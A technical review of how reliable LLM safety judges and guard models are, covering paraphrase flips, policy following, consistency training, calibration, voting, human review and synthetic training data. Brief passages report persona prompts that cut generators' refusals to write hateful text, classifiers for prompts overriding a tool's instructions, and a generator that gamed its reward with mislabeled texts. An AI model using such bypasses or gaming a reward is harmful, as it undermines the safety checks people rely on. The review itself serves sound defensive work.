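A tester needs to know which cases are clear to tell whether a flip came from surface cues or unclear rules. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested five LLM judges on records of AI agents' actions, and called a case ambiguous if its human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard. The researchers reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that the main rewordings kept its meaning. Depending on the judge, between 18% and 43% of flips came from these rewordings on clear cases. Half the sample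 was ambiguous by design, compared with about 10% of the source benchmark, so clear cases would probably account for a larger share of flips in the benchmark's original mix.

The most disruptive of these rewordings moved the policy's exceptions into a section at the front. It flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, above their noise floors. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large judge, did not exceed its noise floor under any rewording that kept the meaning. The paper still calls this model fragile because 31% of its flips were on clear cases, but its noise floor was 6.3%, so most of those flips were probably random.

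### When training outweighs the policy

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges apply the policy they are given. The 13 judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models specialised for safety. People had labelled each request by type of harm and severity, so the researchers could work out the right verdict under any policy. One altered policy classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, even neutral information.

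When judges applied altered policies to 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, they changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the alterations should have changed more than 15%. Removing the original policy changed the judges' average accuracy by at most 0.02.

Deleting the policy is a weaker test than altering it, though, because a policy that matches the model's training will seem to have no effect when deleted.

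The judges could generally follow unusual instructions, and most made no mistakes under an absurd policy that banned only ball sports. But when the texts contained real harm and no sport, Tiny Aya and the Claude models got 15–45% of them wrong. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, and removing all mention of safety, raised accuracy and more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed under the altered policies. This takes almost no effort to try, but the judges still changed fewer verdicts than they should have.

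*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* tested whether more detailed prompts correct a model's mistakes. Nine models labelled 1,000 texts from each of five toxicity datasets, first with only the name of the task, then with definitions, examples or both. The more detailed prompts corrected 34.8% of the initial errors, but only 20.8% of errors made with more than 90% confidence. Adding each dataset's own definition raised accuracy by an average of 1.7 points across all nine models and 2.2 points across the six in the main analysis.

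Some of the confident "errors" may be correct answers that were marked wrong because of mistakes in the human labels. A prompt should not change those answers, so prompts may work somewhat better than these figures suggest. When the researchers repeated the test on a dataset built to reduce one kind of label bias, prompts still corrected fewer than half of each model's errors.

The definition supplied to the models affected how many texts they flagged. When the researchers used definitions from other datasets, narrow ones made the models flag too few texts, by 7–12 points, and broad ones made them flag too many, by 9–13 points. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% in all cases, so high confidence isn't evidence that the definition is the right one.

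Weng and colleagues found that switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed far more verdicts, between 32% and 71%, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. If half of these cases were also ambiguous, about half the verdicts should have changed, so DeepSeek probably changed too many (71%) and Claude Haiku too few (32%).

These findings are compatible if models switch easily between familiar standards but tend not to follow policies that contradict their training. Strict and lenient policies are both common, but few policies treat every mention of self-harm as safe. No experiment here tests this explanation directly, and newer models may follow unusual policies better.

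An operator can look for a model whose learned idea of harm is already close to the policy. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate on the same dataset, with a partial correlation of 0.41. This accounts for only about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy, so the comparison can help shortlist models but can't replace testing them on labelled texts.

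Developers can also train a model to read the policy. *CoPE* (2025) uses contradictory policies that give the same text different labels, so the model can't learn the right answer from the text alone. This goes further than deleting categories, as Llama Guard's training does, but it takes more work because each policy must be precise enough for people to apply consistently.

### Consistency training

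Pinneri and Louizos reduced guard models' reliance on surface cues by training them to give every paraphrase of a reply the same score. The method needs no human labels.

The training starts from the same kind of filtered paraphrases as the flip tests. The guard model estimates the probability that each version of a reply is safe. Suppose the estimates for five versions are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies three as unsafe and two as safe.

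The method next converts each probability $p$ to log-odds, which spread out scores near 0 and 1:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The five values become −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 1.39 and 2.94. Bowley's skewness then compares the quartiles, here −0.85, −0.41 and 1.39:

$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1} \approx 0.6$$

The positive skew means a few versions look much safer than the rest, so the method sets the training target at the 25th percentile, which is −0.85, or a probability of 0.30. It uses the 75th percentile for a negative skew and the 40th for a roughly symmetric set.

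The L1 loss is the average distance between the scores and the target $\hat{p}$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat{p}| = \frac{0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.65}{5} = 0.27$$

Training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce this loss. The scores of 0.80 and 0.95 need to drop the most, and if they get close to 0.30, all five versions will count as unsafe.

A plain average would have set the target at 0.53, teaching the model to call the reply safe even though it had called most versions unsafe. The loss also contains no correct labels, so a model could reduce it to zero by giving every text the same score. If most training replies look safe, most averages are high, and the model can become consistent by scoring everything as safe. Pinneri and Louizos saw signs of this after training on averages, when some models no longer gave any reply a clearly unsafe score. Accuracy fell by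 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones, relative to their starting levels.

The skew-based target can fail too. For scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the skew is negative and the target is 0.70. If the reply is harmful and the model detects the harm with only two of the wordings, training teaches it to miss the harm with all five.

The table shows the published results, in percent, before and after skew-based training. All flips are any-paraphrase flips, and the average flip rate weights clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe replies equally.

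| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy | Flips among replies first scored safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 72.5 → 74.5 | 0.5 → 1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 68.7 → 72.0 | 1.3 → 2.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 80.8 → 82.9 | 1.5 → 2.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 | 1.1 → 1.8 |
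| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 48.0 → 49.1 | 0.8 → 3.6 |

The paper measures accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled replies, so the accuracy gains for five of the six models are good evidence that training did more than make their verdicts uniform. ShieldGemma still got more than half of these replies wrong, so its better stability is of little use. Two of the average flip rates after training are also doubtful, because the paper's own figures for the three bands average 27.8% for the larger Llama Guard and 5.3% for the larger Granite Guardian.

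More worryingly, flips among replies first scored safe rose for five of the six models (last column). For the larger Llama Guard, flips among replies first scored unsafe fell from 59.1% to 50.0%, but its total number of flips would still have risen if fewer than about 10% of replies were first scored unsafe and that share didn't change with training. Real traffic often has far fewer harmful replies than that.

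The training also had mixed effects on the exaggerated styles, such as pirate talk, that the models hadn't seen. The larger Granite Guardian's flip rate fell from 20.0% to 16.7% for clearly unsafe replies, but rose from 68.9% to 72.0% for ambiguous ones and from 18.9% to 26.9% for clearly safe ones. Both Llama Guards also flipped more often on clearly safe replies. Only the two ShieldGemma models and the smaller Granite Guardian flipped less often on all three kinds of reply. Developers should therefore train on the styles they expect in use and hold out a few others for testing.

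The method needs only one GPU with 32 GB of memory, but it requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on a model available only through an API. It also can't correct an error that the classifier makes under every wording. Poor paraphrases may teach the classifier to ignore real differences. After training, the larger Llama Guard's safety score for "Prevent any unauthorized access" fell from 0.90 to 0.44, so a sentence that normally sounds like routine security advice would count as unsafe.

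### Calibration

Calibration makes scores more honest about uncertainty. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a number $T$ chosen on labelled texts:

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

Temperature scaling can't flip a verdict, or prevent a flip, at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. With $T = 5$, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69 and a score of 0.65 becomes 0.53, so both remain above 0.5.

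Hu tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks and found that all six were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

Calibration can nevertheless appear to reduce flips when it only moves replies from one score band to another. For the larger ShieldGemma, Pinneri and Louizos report that temperature scaling cut the flip rate among ambiguous replies from 50% to 3.2% in this way. When replies were split at the threshold of 0.5, the flip rates were identical before and after scaling.

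Another method, contextual calibration, estimates a classifier's general bias from an almost empty input, such as a single space, and corrects for it. The correction shifts scores up or down, which can change verdicts, but a general shift won't correct for a cue that affects only some texts. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that contextual calibration improved guard models' calibration more on requests, while temperature scaling helped more on replies.

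### Clearer rubrics

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, Cisco, 2026) describes using long rulebooks to settle disputed cases. The harassment rulebook has more than 300 lines of criteria, exclusions and examples. When models from different developers disagreed, an AI system traced the disagreement to a section of the rulebook and drafted a change for a person to review.

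The researchers compared the rulebooks with one-paragraph definitions on real ChatGPT conversations, weighting the results to match normal traffic. For harassing intent, GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the one-paragraph definition and on 0.4 with the rulebook, a 57-fold reduction. Most of the remaining disagreements they checked by hand were ambiguous.

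Some of that reduction probably comes from a narrower definition. The rulebooks exclude hostility towards the AI and fiction without a real target, for example, so the models may agree more because they flag less. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would help to show whether this happened. The experiment compared different models given the same rulebook wording, so it doesn't show how often one model's verdict would flip if the rulebook were reworded.

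Only a capable model can apply a long rulebook reliably. In 93% of the disagreements between the small GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not, often because Nano matched a keyword and missed the exclusion that followed. The rulebook also makes every call longer, and each revision needs a new test, particularly if it moves an exception.

A shorter instruction may be enough for surface cues. Zhou and colleagues found that one judge responded much less to added tone when its rubric was limited to content.

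### Combining several verdicts

Running the same prompt several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random noise, but it makes systematic errors more consistent. If a judge mislabels a text in 20% of runs, the majority of three independent runs is wrong about 10% of the time. If it mislabels the text in 80% of runs, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time.

Voting across differently worded prompts is more likely to help, since a cue in one prompt may be absent from the others. Weng and colleagues leave this test to future work. They found very little overlap between the cases on which different models flipped, which suggests that a vote across models could cancel many flips caused by wording.

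Voting improves accuracy much less when the judges share mistakes. If $K$ equally accurate judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$K_{eff} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to just over two independent ones on tasks unrelated to harm. In *SLMJury* (2026), where models check whether answers are correct, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points at three times the cost.

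To try voting, an operator can start with three prompts and a small set of texts with trusted labels. The labelled texts show the mistakes the prompts share, which voting cannot correct.

### Sending uncertain texts to people

Human review suits texts near the threshold, where neither rewriting the text nor taking a vote makes the score much more informative. Hu simulated sending the less confident half of each model's verdicts to people. The error rate on the other half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, down from 17.3% on all the texts. For OLMo-2-7B it fell only from 32% to 24.7%, because the model was confident in many of its errors.

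Reviewing half of real traffic would be far too expensive for most operators. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) weighs the cost of errors against the cost of review. Suppose a review costs $0.50, a missed harmful text $10 and a false alarm $2. If a text has a calibrated probability $s$ of being harmful, letting it through costs $10s$ dollars on average and blocking it costs $2(1-s)$ dollars. Review is cheaper than either when $s$ is between 0.05 and 0.75, assuming the reviewer is always right. An overconfident classifier would put too few texts in this range, which is the main practical reason to calibrate it first.

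A score band misses texts that the classifier confidently gets wrong because of a surface cue. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) instead compares the moderation decisions on an English text and on a version that mixes languages, and sends the case to a person if they differ. The same check could use ordinary paraphrases. It needs at least one extra rewrite and one extra verdict per text, so an operator might apply it only where a mistake would be serious. It also can't catch an error that the classifier makes on both versions.

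Reviewers can't settle a case that the policy leaves open. Berlin and Swanda had three people apply the same rulebook to HarmBench conversations. The three people disagreed in 30% of the conversations about whether the user intended a non-violent crime, while three LLMs disagreed in 8%. The people sometimes chose a related category or reacted to alarming words without applying the rules, so more training might help. If trained reviewers still disagree about a text, it should go to whoever maintains the policy, who can add a ruling for similar cases.

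## Building synthetic training data that cover real use

A classifier can be stable under rewording and still miss a kind of harmful text that its training data lacked. A kind of harmful text can drop out of synthetic data at any stage, from the list of harms to the final filter. Two pipelines illustrate the stages. Padhi and colleagues at IBM built the synthetic part of Granite Guardian's data in 2024, using generators that are now old. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) presents a newer method that needs only a written policy and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples.

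### From a policy to a list of kinds

For harmful requests, Padhi and colleagues started with four broad categories (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses) and divided them into 13 subcategories and then into narrow topics. Two Mixtral models received one topic at a time and wrote five requests that a chatbot should refuse, so the models never received a harm missing from the list. People who label real texts can notice harms that nobody listed. In its guidelines, IBM told annotators to mark anything unsafe by common sense, even outside the six named categories of harm. None of the six names self-harm, for example, though an annotator could count it as violence.

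In BARRED, a language model lists the "dimensions" along which texts can differ, then many possible values for each. For the shed example, one dimension might be how openly the user admits that the shed isn't theirs. Mazza and Levi found that accuracy rose with the number of values, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Two features of the method limit its coverage. The prompt restricts the list to dimensions that affect the correct verdict, so it leaves out spelling, tone and layout, which shouldn't change a classifier's verdict but can. Also, each text is generated from one value of one dimension, and the rest is left to the generator. Six dimensions with ten values each give 60 single settings but a million combinations, so a request that is short, misspelt and indirect could be missing even if the list contains all three properties.

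### Wording that generators leave out

Padhi and colleagues asked their generators for requests that were as specific and realistic as possible, but real requests are often vague. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) classed 29.0% of people's messages as short, compared with 1.0% of those GPT-4o wrote as the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. Both groups used about the same number of words, so long-windedness may depend on the model and prompt. According to *TRACER* (2026), typos, filler words and unfinished sentences are common in real dialogues and often absent from model-written ones. None of these studies covers harmful requests, but a generator that makes ordinary customers too clear and polite probably does the same when it simulates people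 who want something harmful.

Generators also refuse to write some texts. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that three models refused 96–100% of direct requests for hateful training text. Giving each model a persona to write as lowered the refusal rates to 29.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 79.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 87.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. The texts that models do write are unlikely to be a random sample of those requested. If a model refuses 60% of requests about one group and 95% about another, equal numbers of requests produce eight times as many texts about the first. Developers should therefore count refusals separately for each kind of text.

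Models that no longer refuse to write toxic text can still produce repetitive text. In *Lessons Learned from Generation of Toxic Texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) altered models internally so that they would turn neutral sentences into toxic ones. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, compared with 2,678 times in the human-written data. The researchers then trained models to rewrite toxic text politely. Training on human-written data gave a joint score for politeness, fluency and preserved meaning of 0.481, while training on synthetic data gave scores between 0.322 and 0.459.

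The insult counts don't fit well with the researchers' explanation that narrow vocabulary is to blame. One synthetic set contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, but led to a score of only 0.338. Another contained 310 and led to the best score of any synthetic set, so counting distinct words is a poor test of coverage. The source sentences mattered more, since every generator's data worked worse when it started from negative reviews.

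Showing the generator some real examples often helps. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 texts per label for each of ten tasks. They trained small classifiers on either these texts or an equal number of real ones, then tested all the classifiers on real texts. The table gives macro-F1 (%) for one of these classifiers, BERT, on six of the tasks. The second column gives the agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) among crowd workers who labelled some of the test texts.

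| Task | Agreement between people | Real data | Synthetic, no examples | Synthetic, with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.51 | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Spam messages | 0.27 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 0.30 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 0.03 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 0.01 | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 0.06 | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

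Synthetic data did worst on tasks that people considered subjective, and Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's examples for those tasks covered less of the variety in real data. Harm is also partly subjective, so synthetic data for harm classifiers may have the same problem, although none of the ten tasks was about harm.

The drop for humour may have more to do with the dataset than with subjectivity. The crowd workers barely agreed on what was humorous, yet BERT matched 97% of the dataset's labels after training on real data. It must have learned cues peculiar to that dataset, perhaps differences between the sources of the jokes and those of the other texts. A generator that had seen no examples couldn't reproduce such cues. Either way, including real examples in the generator's prompt improved BERT's score on nine of the ten tasks.

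### Harmless counterparts

A classifier trained on harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones can learn to flag alarming words. To counter this, Padhi and colleagues included ten kinds of harmless request that look harmful, such as a question about how to smash a tennis ball. They also varied the replies by sending each harmless request to a model three times, once with a note to comply, once with a note to refuse, and once with no note. Some harmless requests were therefore paired with refusals, so a refusal didn't reveal whether the request was harmful.

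Synthetic data can also lack whole kinds of reply. *Aegis2.0* (2025) used an early Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests, so its data contained too few refusals. It added 5,200 pairs in which another model refused, explained the dangers or steered the user towards a safer topic.

The harmful and harmless texts should come from the same source. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes classifiers trained for two AI tools at JPMorgan, a search engine for financial reports and a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. The harmless queries came from real users and the violating ones from a generator, so a classifier could do well in training just by detecting machine-written text. To make this harder, a second model receives one real and one synthetic query, predicts which is which and generates an explanation, which is used to revise the generator's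 prompt.

Compared with an unrevised prompt, this raised macro-F1 on real queries labelled by people from 0.86 to 0.92 for detecting attempts to override the search engine's instructions, and from 0.45 to 0.66 for detecting off-topic questions to the chatbot. But the off-topic classifier was right on only 76% of queries, and labelling every query on-topic would have been right on 77%. Having one generator write both classes would remove the shortcut more directly.

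### Labels and filters

The easiest way to label synthetic text is by the instruction that produced it, so a comment counts as harmful if the prompt asked for a harmful one. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), people checked 100 generated comments. Individual annotators matched the intended label 88.8% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched it 96% of the time. That is fairly good, but the failures may be concentrated in the subtle cases that a developer most wants to include. For Granite Guardian, three people labelled each of about 2,000 synthetic request-reply pairs.

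BARRED deliberately generates borderline cases, where copied labels are least reliable, and checks the labels through a debate between models. An "advocate" defends the intended label, and two judges must both accept it within two rounds. If they don't, the generator revises the text, and the program discards the text after repeated failures. In a comparison by Mazza and Levi, a classifier trained on data checked by debate got 85% of a human-made test right. The classifier got 58% when trained on unchecked data and 53% when the generator criticised its own work.

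The debate can also remove difficult cases. In one example, the policy limits how often a customer may repeat a message, and the customer asks three similar questions about a bet, one with its meaning reversed. The judges disagreed about whether this counted as repetition, so the generator replaced one of the questions with an unrelated one, which made the case easy. The paper presents this change as an improvement. The new label is more reliable, but the training set has lost a case of the kind it was supposed to cover. GPT-5-mini also played every role in the debate, so the debate would not catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

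The next table compares accuracy on human-made and synthetic tests. GPT-4.1-nano is the small model that Mazza and Levi trained on BARRED data.

| Task | Nano before training, human test | Nano after training, human test | GPT-5-mini, human test | Nano after training, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Employees' locations | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
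| Rules for research plans | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Health advice | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

These tasks are narrower than most harm policies, but the training clearly worked. The synthetic test overstated performance on three of the four tasks. For health advice, the error rate was about 1% on the synthetic test, compared with 11% on the human-made test. A person had verified every synthetic label, so wrong labels are an unlikely cause. The generated borderline cases were probably easier than the ordinary texts in the human-made test.

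Filters meant to remove wrong labels can also remove unusual texts. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, treat every generated label as doubtful. One of their filters drops a text if a small classifier, after training, still assigns its label a low probability. Applied to existing public data, this filter raised F1 on all four test sets, so many of the dropped texts were probably mislabeled. But it can also drop correctly labeled examples of a rare kind of harm, so someone should read a sample of the discarded texts from each category.

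Ilin and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator for texts that the classifier got wrong. The generator soon learned to earn the reward by producing unsafe text labeled "safe" and safe text labeled "unsafe", so rewarding difficulty is useful only if an independent check confirms the labels.

### Why weighting can't fill a gap

Suppose a synthetic set contains every kind of text, but in the wrong proportions. Weighting can correct for that. Let $P(k)$ be the share of kind $k$ in real use, $Q(k)$ its share in the synthetic set and $e_k$ the classifier's error rate on it. Then

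$$\text{error}_{real} = \sum_k P(k)\,e_k = \sum_k Q(k)\,\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}\,e_k$$

Each synthetic text of kind $k$ should get the weight $P(k)/Q(k)$. The formula requires $Q(k)$ to be above zero for every kind that occurs in real use. It also assumes that $e_k$ is the same for synthetic and real texts of kind $k$.

Here is an invented example with two kinds of request:

| Kind | Real share | Synthetic share | Error rate | Weight |
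|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, full sentences | 70% | 95% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Short and misspelt | 30% | 5% | 30% | 6 |

The error rate on the synthetic set is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%. In real use it is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 30% = 11.8%. Weighting the synthetic errors to match real use also gives 11.8%, but this weighted estimate is less precise because only 50 of every 1,000 synthetic texts are short and misspelt, and each has a weight of 6. With 1,000 texts, its 95% interval is about ±4 percentage points, compared with ±2 if the texts had the real proportions.

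If short, misspelt requests make up 30% of real use but the generator writes none, a classifier with a 4% error rate on the synthetic data could have a real error rate anywhere from 2.8%, if it gets all the missing requests right, to 32.8%, if it gets them all wrong. Weighting can't correct for the gap, because the weight would be 0.3 divided by zero and there are no texts to apply it to. It fails in training for the same reason.

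A language model rarely gives a text a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has much the same effect. If a kind of text makes up one in a million of a generator's outputs, a set of 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of containing an example.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, prove more general versions of these results. They assume that each input has the same right label in the synthetic and real data. If the synthetic data cover everything in the real data and the weights have an upper limit, training on synthetic data reduces the real error at the same rate as training on real data, up to a constant factor. If part of the real data lies outside the synthetic data, a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on the synthetic data and as wrong as possible on the missing part. Neither more synthetic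 data nor a small average distance between the two sets can rule this out.

Odunlami and colleagues used pictures of big cats and bears to build a classifier that does well on synthetic images but fails on real ones. Four image generators recreated real photographs from written captions, producing 32,200 images. The researchers then trained a model on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error rate was 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. The experiment proves that such a classifier can exist, but ordinary training would almost never produce one, as the researchers acknowledge. When they trained 90 different networks on synthetic images alone, the networks with lower synthetic error usually had lower real error too. For the best generator, synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error. A synthetic test can therefore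 help rank classifiers even if it gives the wrong error rate for all of them.

One of their theorems restores a guarantee even without overlap, provided that neither the classifier's score nor the true probability of a label changes abruptly between similar inputs. A correct verdict on a synthetic input then holds for real inputs within a certain distance, and the extra error is at most the share of real inputs beyond that distance. However, Pinneri and Louizos found a guard model that scored two similar refusals very differently. If rewording can change a classifier's score this much, a correct verdict on a synthetic text guarantees little about similar texts, so the classifier needs denser coverage than a stable one.

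### How far one kind carries over to another

Leaving a kind of conversation out of the training data does little damage if the classifier can learn to recognise it from the other kinds. Checkervarty measured how often this happens for activation probes. The study covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept has four to six evaluation sets, and each set represents one kind of conversation. The 14 sets contain 6,462 conversations in total.

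Four generators produced 600 conversations per concept from each of two prompts. The general prompt defined the concept and gave an example, and the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. The main probes used activations from Gemma-3-27B and trained on between 10 and 590 samples, with eight random draws at each size.

For harmful replies, the four kinds were decisions by an AI in an institutional role, advice on personal dilemmas, answers to requests that a chatbot should refuse, and answers to everyday requests. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four sets. For generated data, it is also averaged over the four generators. The "real" samples came from the same sources as the evaluation sets but shared no conversations with them.

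| Training samples | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, general prompt | 0.744 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.887 |
| Generated, detailed prompt | 0.639 | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Real | 0.612 | 0.820 | 0.928 | 0.948 | – |

The probes improved little after about 80 generated samples, and 80 real samples worked better than 590 generated ones. Describing the kinds of sample in the prompt hardly helped for this concept. Most of the shortfall was in the set of everyday requests, where probes trained on 590 generated samples scored only 0.74, compared with 0.93–0.97 on the other three sets.

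The advantage of real samples may be partly artificial. In the everyday set, the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections with different user requests, so a probe trained on real samples could learn to tell the collections apart. A language model that audited the doubtful labels in this set rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because they described the request instead of the reply.

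To measure how many samples each kind needs, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC $A$ at each training size $n$:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

$L$ is the curve's starting level, $U$ the level it approaches and $k$ its steepness. The half-gain size $m$ is the number of samples at which the probe has made half its total gain. For each evaluation set, the study compared three kinds of training data: only samples of the same kind, the whole mixed set, and the mixed set without that kind. The transfer AUROC comes from probes trained on one kind and tested on the others. The medians below are for generated samples first and real ones second.

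| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7, 12 | 7, 9 | 11, 17 |
| Half-gain size, mixed set | 8, 16 | 18, 20 | 117, 75 |
| Gain kept without the own kind | 95%, 95% | 90%, 76% | 67%, 51% |
| Transfer AUROC | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.86, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.59 |

For every concept, a kind of conversation needed about 7 to 11 generated samples of its own to reach half its gain. The concepts differed in how much samples of other kinds helped. For high-stakes situations, samples of one kind could replace those of another almost completely, while for instruction-following each kind largely needed its own. Harmful replies were in between.

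When one kind of sample was left out of the training data, probes for harmful replies kept a median of 90% of their gain on that kind. They kept only 35% when the missing samples were requests that a chatbot should refuse, a problem that a developer who looked only at the median would have missed.

Testing only on generated text also makes coverage look better than it is. For harmful replies, the transfer AUROC was 0.86 on generated text and 0.75 on real text. Most of the difference seems to come from the test texts, not the training texts. On the other kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets, probes trained on generated samples scored 0.73 and probes trained on real samples scored 0.74. Generated conversations of different kinds may resemble each other because the same model wrote them, which would make transfer between them too easy.

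Several popular remedies did little to improve detection of harmful replies. Combining the output of four generators had almost no effect, and ten rounds of searching for conversations that fooled the probe raised the average AUROC by less than 0.01. Filtering out samples with telltale words made no difference for any of the three concepts.

Prompts based on real conversations did much better on the everyday requests. Claude Opus 5 wrote five prompts after reading samples from that set, and the resulting data brought the fitted level to 0.87–0.92, compared with 0.71–0.79 for the detailed prompt. But the model had also read the evaluation conversations, so the improvement is probably exaggerated.

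Checkervarty reports that Kirch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, found that the effect of how training data are generated varied greatly between behaviours. It was largest for behaviours defined by the intent of a reply rather than its surface form. This agrees with the results for instruction-following, where the detailed prompt raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators. Harm can show in the surface form, as with abusive language, or depend on intent, as with advice that quietly serves a scam.

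The small sample sizes apply to probes, which reuse what a large language model has already learned, and not to guard models fine-tuned on thousands or millions of texts. The sizes are also rough estimates, since the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves. The "real" samples did not come from chatbot traffic and included dilemmas rewritten as conversations and refusals made from templates. Transfer to messier inputs could be worse.

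### Putting a training set together

A developer can start by listing the subjects and forms of text the classifier will receive. Forms include a single vague line, a long pasted document, a story, and a reply that begins with a refusal and then helps anyway. The developer can find kinds of text that the policy doesn't mention by reading complaints, past incidents and a random sample of logs. Each harmful kind also needs a harmless counterpart.

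The generator then writes each kind of text separately, using a prompt that includes a few real examples if any exist, and the program tags every text with its kind. A spreadsheet of refusals and discarded texts by kind will show which kinds are getting too few texts.

To estimate how many samples a probe needs, Checkervarty proposes multiplying the need per kind by

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

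where $K$ is the number of kinds and $T$ the transfer AUROC. With six kinds and a transfer AUROC of 0.86, the multiplier is 2.4. With 0.75, it is 3.5. At 10 samples per kind, the half-gain size would be 24 or 35 samples for the whole set. The rule was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 real sets but only 8 of 13 generated ones. It also gives the point of half the gain, and most probes for harmful replies kept improving until 110 to 350 samples. Since extra generated text is cheap, the estimate is mainly useful for deciding whether every kind needs its own large supply.

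The most informative check is to leave out one kind of example at a time. The developer trains the classifier once on the full set and once without each kind, then compares the full version with each reduced version on real examples of the missing kind. Eight kinds require nine training runs, which take little compute for a probe but a lot for a large guard model. A small model can serve as a first screen, though nobody has shown that small and large models generalize from one kind to another in the same way.

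For this test, the developer should compare false negative and false positive rates at the threshold in use, as well as AUROC. If a classifier gives every text of an unfamiliar kind a lower score, its AUROC within that kind can stay at 1 even when all the harmful texts fall below the threshold.

| Result on real examples of a kind | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Good with and without its synthetic samples | Other kinds cover it | Spend the effort elsewhere |
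| Good with them, poor without them | It needs its own samples | Keep it and look for similar kinds that are missing |
| Poor with them, good after adding real samples | The synthetic version is unlike the real one | Rewrite the prompt from real examples, or keep the real samples |
| Poor in every case | The labels or the policy may be unclear, or the classifier too weak | Have people relabel some of the examples |

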